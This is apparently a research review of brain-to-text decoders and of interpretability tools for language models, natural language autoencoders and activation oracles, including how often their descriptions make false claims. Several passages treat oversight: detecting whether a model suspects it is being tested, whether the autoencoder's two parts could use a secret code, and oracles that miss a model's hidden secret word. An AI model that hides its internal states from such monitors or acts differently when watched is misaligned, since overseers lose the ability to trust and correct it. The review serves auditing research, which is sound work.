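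Two controls make it unlikely that the gist came from the language model alone. Doctrow explains in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, a report for the US National Institutes of Health, that a decoder works only for the person whose scans it was trained on. The decoder also failed to reproduce a story when the listener was naming animals or silently telling a different story. A decoder that only wrote likely English would do equally well in all these cases. The sound reaching the listener's ears was also the same, so the output must depend on how the listener's brain processed it.

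*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) generated descriptions of silent videos from viewers' brain activity. Six people watched short videos in a scanner, and a linear model learned to convert their brain activity into the embeddings of captions that other people had written for the videos. To describe a new video, the method started from a meaningless placeholder. A language model repeatedly suggested words to add or replace, and the method kept the versions whose embeddings best matched the one decoded from the brain. After 100 rounds, the text identified the right video among 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by chance.

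The same decoder, trained only on scans of people watching videos, also worked when people recalled a video from memory, with nearly 40% accuracy for the best participants. Most participants scored close to chance while they were still reading the written cue for which video to recall, so the cue alone probably doesn't explain the result.

Horikawa also tested whether the brain data determine word order, which distinguishes "a bird eats a snake" from "a snake eats a bird". Shuffling the words of the generated descriptions made them worse at distinguishing the right video's captions from those of other videos, even when he used the most fluent shuffled versions. The original descriptions also matched the decoded embeddings better than almost every shuffled version, but this is less informative because the method had selected their wording for that match.

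In another control, Horikawa trained the decoder on captions with their words shuffled, and its descriptions were incoherent. The language model that suggests words therefore doesn't impose good grammar by itself, but the ordinary captions used in training may supply much of the sentence structure. Horikawa acknowledges that the text reflects such prior knowledge as well as brain activity, and calls the method an interpretive interface, not a literal reconstruction.

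### What the recording did not contain

That prior has more influence in captioning systems that feed brain activity directly to a language model. *MindVLM* (2026) notes that most of these systems learn from the captions of MS-COCO, a standard image collection. *MindLLM* (2025) scores its captions by the words and phrases they share with the MS-COCO reference. If a decoder detects only that someone looked at a water sport, the language model can add a man, a surfboard and a wave. Many of those words will match the reference even though the scan supplied none of those details.

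According to *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), systems that generate pictures from brain scans owe much of their apparent success to test images that resemble the training images, and to image generators that invent convincing detail. The paper also describes "output dimension collapse", in which a decoder's predictions stay within the limited range of its training examples. A linear caption decoder such as Horikawa's may similarly be unable to represent a scene unlike those it was trained on. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) adds that researchers have obtained convincing pictures even from randomised brain data, by generating many and keeping the best.

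Identifying the right stimulus among many candidates is a better test than judging quality, but its difficulty depends on the candidates. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) calculates that in a hard enough test with 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one only 1%. With an easier set, a decoder could succeed by recognising the category. If Horikawa's 100 videos fell into 50 categories of two, knowing the category alone would identify the right video half the time. Candidates that differ only in who does what to whom would prevent this.

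A decoder is more convincing if it writes without being given the true words, and if its output gets worse when the recording is noise, comes from another person or is made while the person attends to something else. Tang and colleagues' decoder meets most of these conditions, but the output of the ZuCo decoders in Jo and colleagues' study does not get worse when the recording is noise. *Neurons++* (2026) goes further by changing the fMRI signal and removing or amplifying particular brain regions to see how the generated pictures and videos change.

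None of these controls guarantees that every detail in a description came from the brain. Horikawa's example of a harder case is a video of a man biting a dog. If the decoder's output described a dog biting a man, the participants and action would be correct, but their roles would be based on what usually happens.

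## Does rebuilding a signal from its description prove the description right?

If a second model can rebuild a signal from a text description alone, the text must contain information about that signal. A description can therefore be tested without reference answers by rebuilding the signal and measuring how far it is from the original. Lad and colleagues checked their captions this way, using an image generator to redraw the pictures. Other researchers have used the idea to train models that describe a network's internal activity. The test is good at showing that a description fits one signal better than others, but much worse at showing that the description's claims are true.

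### Training a model to describe activations

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into a code and rebuild the input from that code. In a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), the code is ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced NLAs to explain the internal activity of language models, not of models trained on images or proteins. An NLA describes one *activation* at a time, meaning the list of numbers in one layer of the model at one token. It has two parts:

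- The *verbalizer* receives the activation in place of a word embedding and writes a description of it.
- The *reconstructor* receives only the description and converts it back into a list of numbers.

Training reduces the average squared error between the original activation h and the rebuilt one, R(z), where z is the description:

loss = mean of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

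FVE = 1 − loss / mean of ‖h − mean(h)‖²

An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect.

Both parts start as copies of the model under study. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. So the researchers first train both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

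Here is one step of the main training, with invented numbers. The activation comes from a recipe and has only two numbers, h = (0.6, 0.8).

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the activation, for example "a recipe" and "a legal contract".
2. The reconstructor converts "a recipe" into (0.8, 0.6) and "a legal contract" into (1, 0).
3. The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.80. The rewards are the same numbers with a minus sign, so their average is −0.44.
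4. "A recipe" did better than average, so the update makes the verbalizer more likely to write it for this activation and less likely to write "a legal contract".
5. A separate update moves the reconstructor's output for both descriptions closer to h.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, write the reward as −2(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. The cosines here are 0.96 and 0.60, and this formula gives the same numbers because all the vectors have length 1.

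Nothing in this step checks whether a description is true. The reconstructor trains on whatever the verbalizer wrote, so if the verbalizer describes a recipe's activation as "a legal contract", the reconstructor learns to associate that phrase with that activation. Anthropic, where the researchers work, says nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so it counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The initial summaries and a penalty for drifting from their style keep the text readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose.

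Applying the method to other kinds of model would take some redesign. ESM-2 and most image classifiers can't generate prose, so a copy of one couldn't serve as the verbalizer. A separate language model would have to be trained to take their activations as input.

### What the descriptions get right

Some NLA descriptions survive tests that don't depend on the reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the start of a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's descriptions already mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model went on to use. The researchers edited a description so that "rabbit" became "mouse" and "carrots" became "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two outputs to the model's own activation:

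Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

When the intervention was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although it worked only about half the time. This is decent evidence that the activation contained a plan for the rhyme.

The descriptions also change predictably when activations are added and subtracted. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested four language models on analogies such as "king − man + woman = queen". They combined the activations of the first three words in this way and had the verbalizer describe the result. For activations taken at the word's own position, 80–87% of descriptions contained the fourth word, and almost none contained the subtracted word. The verbalizer had never been trained on such combinations, so its words must be connected to directions in the model's activations in a fairly regular way.

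The FVE fell only slightly when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, so the two parts don't seem to have developed a secret code either.

Even so, the descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was processing, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. The errors tend to be in the details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often true, as were claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking any conclusion by another method.

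### Identifying an activation without describing it

Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently built a similar system for the language model Qwen3-8B. To test whether its descriptions were specific, Chalnev used it to describe 1,000 activations and rebuild a vector from each description. The rebuilt vector was closest to its own original 95.7% of the time. Chalnev warns that this mostly confirms that the system can turn activations into text and back, not that the descriptions are good.

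He then asked yes/no questions about the text behind each activation. GPT-5 answered them using the description and scores for how much each part of it contributed to rebuilding the vector. A linear probe predicted the answers from the activation itself. The table gives accuracy at the last token of each text.

| Question | Linear probe | From the description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
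| What is the person's gender? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is it about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The language result is partly unfair, because the system had trained only on English text. After training on several languages, it scored 78.5%. The descriptions show a similar gap in arithmetic. Given the activation just before the answer to a problem with a two-digit result, the system never named the right number in 50 attempts, though the right first digit appeared in 52% of its descriptions. A probe could read that digit correctly from the activation every time.

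Such a system can find the right activation among 1,000 and still miss a lot, because ten yes/no facts that each halve the candidates are enough to find it (2¹⁰ is 1,024). A rough topic and a few details can supply those facts, even if other details are wrong. In one example, the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description was about Sarah giving away marbles.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness is built into the training objective. In their example, the first half of a description lists apologetic words that trigger an activation, such as "sorry", and the second half adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first half identifies the activation, which may be enough to rebuild it without the second half's claim about what the activation does. Replacing that claim with one that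 the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt vector.

An invented example shows how a false description can get a perfect score. Suppose a protein model's activation is (1, 0) for every protein that binds zinc and (0, 1) for every protein that binds iron. The model uses this activation only to predict which metal a protein binds. Three separately trained NLAs describe the activation (1, 0) as follows:

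| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Is the description true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Binds zinc" | (1, 0) | 0 | Yes |
| "Binds copper" | (1, 0) | 0 | No |
| "Binds zinc, which the model uses to predict where the protein goes in the cell" | (1, 0) | 0 | Only the first two words |

The second NLA succeeds because its reconstructor has learned that "copper" stands for (1, 0). A biologist could expose the error by checking the proteins, but paraphrasing the description wouldn't expose it, since "attaches to copper ions" would probably lead to the same vector. In the third NLA, the reconstructor ignores everything after "zinc". The false claim there is about the model, so testing it requires changing the activation and watching the model's predictions rather than checking the proteins.

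In practice, a reconstructor already trained on English is unlikely to swap zinc and copper. An unsupported clause like the one in the third description is a bigger concern, because the reconstruction error doesn't penalize the verbalizer for including it.

### How much does one false claim cost?

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A language model rewrote the NLA's descriptions so that one claim became false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor then converted the original and altered descriptions into vectors, and the test counted a success if the original's vector was closer to the real activation. The test favours the NLA because it uses the real activation, which a human reader doesn't have.

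Original descriptions won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. They won only 60.2% of comparisons with altered versions containing one false claim. That figure comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval, 47% to 73%, includes chance. The altered descriptions were matched to their own activation among 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals.

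The reconstruction score penalised harmless rewording far more than a false claim. The vector rebuilt from an original description was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. A false claim increased that error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

The 60.2% figure may understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true, but NLA descriptions contain many errors, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims. That would pull the result towards 50%. The study also covers only one NLA, and only claims that can be checked against the conversation.

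Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a weak preference for true claims by a different method. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the results were noisy for individual texts. Deleting a false claim on a related subject also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that a reconstructor that rewards closeness to the subject would be expected to produce this order, because true claims are usually the closest. They add that if the objective penalised false claims, such claims should have become rarer during training.

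Denamganaï also describes a more direct test of the objective, in which Zhang and Turner trained one NLA from ordinary initial descriptions and another from implausible ones. The two ended with almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. Learning to reconstruct well had done very little to correct the implausible descriptions the second NLA started from.

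The objection is harder to settle for claims about the model's own processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was in a test. Nobody can observe such a suspicion, so they changed conditions that should affect it. For example, when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the descriptions tended to mention a test less often. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only encoded how artificial the prompt looked would give the same result. The experiment shows that something in the model tracks the difference, but "the model believes it is in a test" is one of several interpretations.

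One proposed check uses the NLA's own reconstructor. An auditor edits a clause and rebuilds the activation. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the score doesn't support the clause. If it changes, the auditor can add the difference to the model's activity, as in the rabbit experiment, and see whether the model behaves as the clause implies.

### Evaluating NLAs on known answers

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) take the more practical approach of judging NLAs for Qwen3-8B by whether their descriptions help with auditing tasks with known answers. Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper.

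In one test, Qwen3-8B had to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of a few activations than when given the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained correct information that the model couldn't readily report. It's less clear whether the activations contained that information in the same form, because the verbalizer is itself a language model and may have worked out the answer from other clues. Chalnev raises this problem about his own system. The test also suits weaker models better, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

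Bazzani and Mossing propose four changes to the method:

- The verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one.
- It also receives a weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens.
- In a short final phase of training, a language model rewards claims that it can verify from the text and penalises false ones.
- Some training examples use activations averaged over up to 256 tokens, which makes long texts cheaper to examine.

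An NLA with the first three changes beat the original design on most of the tests. The reward for true claims made the descriptions substantially more accurate about the text, although the NLA became worse at detecting concepts the researchers had planted in the model's activity. The reward also had to be used only briefly, because the descriptions became vague and evasive when Bazzani and Mossing used it throughout training.

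This partly answers the critics by showing that training can reduce false claims. But the improvement came from an outside judge, which supports the argument that reconstruction alone isn't enough. The judge can check only claims about the text, so its reward doesn't directly improve claims about what the model is doing.

The training curves are further evidence of this. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the scores for identifying a book's period and for naming the technique behind a mathematical answer fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may replace information useful to an auditor with details that help rebuild the activation.

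None of the changes clearly helped with the task closest to explaining why a model gave an answer. Qwen3-8B received 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark to find out whether it had caused the error. A language model tried to infer the same thing from the NLA's description. Longer training didn't help either. Bazzani and Mossing think that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

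### Activation oracles and their blind spots

An *activation oracle* is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. In Anthropic's example, a model is trained to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without saying it, and the user can ask the oracle for the word. Unlike an NLA, an oracle trains on questions with known answers, such as what instruction the model had received, so training penalises false answers. However, researchers can write such questions only where they already know what the activation should contain, and the oracle has to generalise from those cases.

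Its answers can still be unreliable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names when asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks. They trained these oracles on one narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse. But they also note that a question gives the oracle a cue to build a plausible answer around, which an NLA doesn't get.

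Some correct answers may also need less insight than they appear to. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that many apparent successes come from "text inversion", in which the oracle recovers the text near an activation and paraphrases it without reading anything deeper. Oracles can do this because much of their training consists of predicting the words near an activation. The paper also found many answers too vague to be proved wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* changed the training data to discourage text inversion and reports modest reductions in vagueness and hallucination.

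Training an oracle on the model it has to examine can make the oracle worse. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with different secret words, such as "leaf" and "moon". They then trained oracles on the activations of these copies and asked each oracle for the secret word. The table gives the results for copies that were trained only on the game and gave helpful hints.

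| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

For copies trained to refuse to give the word away, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

Linear probes could still detect the secret word inside an oracle that failed to name it, so the failure came from how the oracle turned its input into an answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore traces of the word because they were present in all its training activations, whatever the correct answer was. An auditor who relied on that oracle could easily conclude that the model had no secret.
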